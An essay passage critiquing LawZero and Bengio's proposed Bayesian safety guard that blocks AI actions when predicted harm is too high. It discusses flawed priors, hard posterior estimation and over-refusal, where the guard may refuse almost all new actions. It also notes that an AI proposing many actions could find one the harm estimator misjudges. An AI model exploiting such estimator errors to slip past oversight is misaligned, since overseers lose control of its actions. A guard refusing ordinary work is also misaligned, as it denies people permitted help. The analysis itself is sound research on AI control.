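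The 2026 guard is less cautious than the 2024 one in another respect. It blocks an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much compared with withholding it. Those predictions approximate the average over all theories, so a theory that predicts harm can have little effect if its posterior is small, as happened with theory C. Designers would have to set a strict threshold to make up for this.

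LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and says the paper proposes experiments to test those assumptions. None of the three papers on LawZero's research page reports a working guard. They are the 2025 plan, a non-technical overview and a study of whether language models notice disturbances to their own internal activity. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing AI models.

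### Whether the true theory is in the prior

All the bounds from 2024 require the true theory to have a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues use coin tosses to show what can happen when it doesn't. Suppose the coin is fair, but the guard's only two theories are that it lands heads 60 percent of the time or 40 percent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60 percent by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 400 tosses, one side leads by 20 or more about a third of the time, which is enough for the guard to assign a wrong theory a probability above 99.9 percent. If the tosses continue, the guard keeps switching between the two theories forever.

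A theory that is close to the truth may not be enough, because it can predict most data well and still be badly wrong about harm. If the data are independent and none of the candidate theories is true, the posterior concentrates on those closest to the truth in relative entropy, which measures how much worse they predict the data. Suppose the real chance of a catastrophe is one in a million. One theory puts it at one in a billion but gets everything else right, while a rival has the correct chance of catastrophe but predicts 51 percent for a common event whose real probability is 50 percent. The first theory is over 30 times closer to the truth in relative entropy, so the posterior would favour it even though it understates the chance of catastrophe a thousandfold.

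Designers could include every theory that a computer program can express, with more weight on shorter programs. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues have something like this in mind, and point out that programs could express every known scientific model. This is a good argument that the true theory has a prior above zero, but not that the prior is large enough to be useful. If each extra bit halves the weight, a theory 1,000 bits long has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be smaller still. A thousand bits is about 125 characters of text, far too short for a model of the climate. A shorter list of theories would allow a larger α but be more likely to omit the true one.

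Some evidence could expose a bad prior. After 400 tosses with 200 heads, a statistician would notice that the result is about four standard deviations from what either the 60 percent theory or the 40 percent theory predicts. Developers could also check whether the guard's worst-case estimates had covered the accidents that happened. Both checks are worth doing, but because they depend on past events, they can't show that the list includes a correct theory of an untried action with catastrophic effects.

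*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the 2024 paper, asks whether anyone can enforce the conditions of such a guarantee without assuming what it was supposed to establish. For this guard, the answer seems to be no in the cases that matter most, because to choose α, designers need a lower limit on the prior of a theory they haven't identified. They can know that limit for the slot machine, where they wrote the list of theories, but not for the climate.

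Under V&V 40, the collection of theories would still count as one model with total influence. If a hundred theories share a prior and a data set, their agreement that an action is acceptable is not a hundred independent pieces of evidence. The guard therefore mostly shifts the demand for credibility from the model to the prior. This helps because it is easier to include the truth among many theories than to get a single model right, but the top grade for applicability remains just as hard to reach.

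### Whether anyone can calculate the posterior

Even a perfect prior would help little if the guard miscalculated the posterior. A realistic set of theories would be far too large to check one by one, so Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the posteriors and search for cautious theories. They expect finding the theories to keep will be much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

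The guard must be accurate even about improbable theories, which is difficult. Suppose the only theory that predicts a disaster has a posterior probability of 1 in 100,000, and the guard finds theories by drawing random samples. By the 3/p rule, it would need about 300,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of drawing that theory at least once. A search aimed at harmful theories could be much faster, but failing to find one wouldn't prove that none exists. An AI that proposes many actions may also find one for which the network's estimate of harm is wrong, which the paper lists as an open problem.

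Developers could test the network on small problems where they can calculate the exact posterior. Good results would be decent evidence that it works on problems of similar size, but it would have to work on much larger ones. A forum post with the paper's title, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. That description is fair because applying the theorem to the network would depend on tests and judgement.

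### What caution costs

Defenders of such guards reply that a guard becomes more cautious when it knows less. If the data don't settle whether a coolant is dangerous, theories that predict an accident keep some weight, so the guard refuses. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues likewise recommend wide safety margins, and withholding an answer when uncertainty is large. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that a guard can reject questions whose premises it assigns almost no probability, because its estimates are unreliable in those cases.

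This reply holds when ignorance appears as disagreement between theories, but it fails when all the theories omit the same thing. If every theory had left out the lithium-7 reaction, as the designers of Castle Bravo did, the guard would have found no disagreement about the yield. Defenders can answer that a broad enough prior would include the reaction, but a broader prior also makes the guard refuse more often.

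With a prior over all programs, the guard might refuse almost everything new. Any successful theory has a variant that adds one exception, in which a particular untried action causes a disaster. If the exception takes 50 bits to write, the variant has about 10⁻¹⁵ of the original's weight, and no data can count against it until somebody tries the action. An α below 10⁻³⁰¹ would keep this variant, so the guard would reject the action, and the AI could do very little even though the theorem would be true.

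Bengio and colleagues recognise that simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions however much data the guard has. They suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour, which would rule out theories that predict harm from the demonstrated actions. Demonstrations would help less with actions that no human has taken, which are part of the reason people would want a powerful AI. When the guard refuses an action, it also doesn't learn whether the action would have been safe, so without other evidence it may keep refusing indefinitely.

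Withholding an answer is not always safe either. The 2026 guard is based on the assumption that it is the conservative choice, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that situations where it carries risk need separate analysis. An AI that balances a power grid has to keep matching supply to demand, so if its guard rejects every option, a fallback must take control, and that fallback would need its own evidence of safety.
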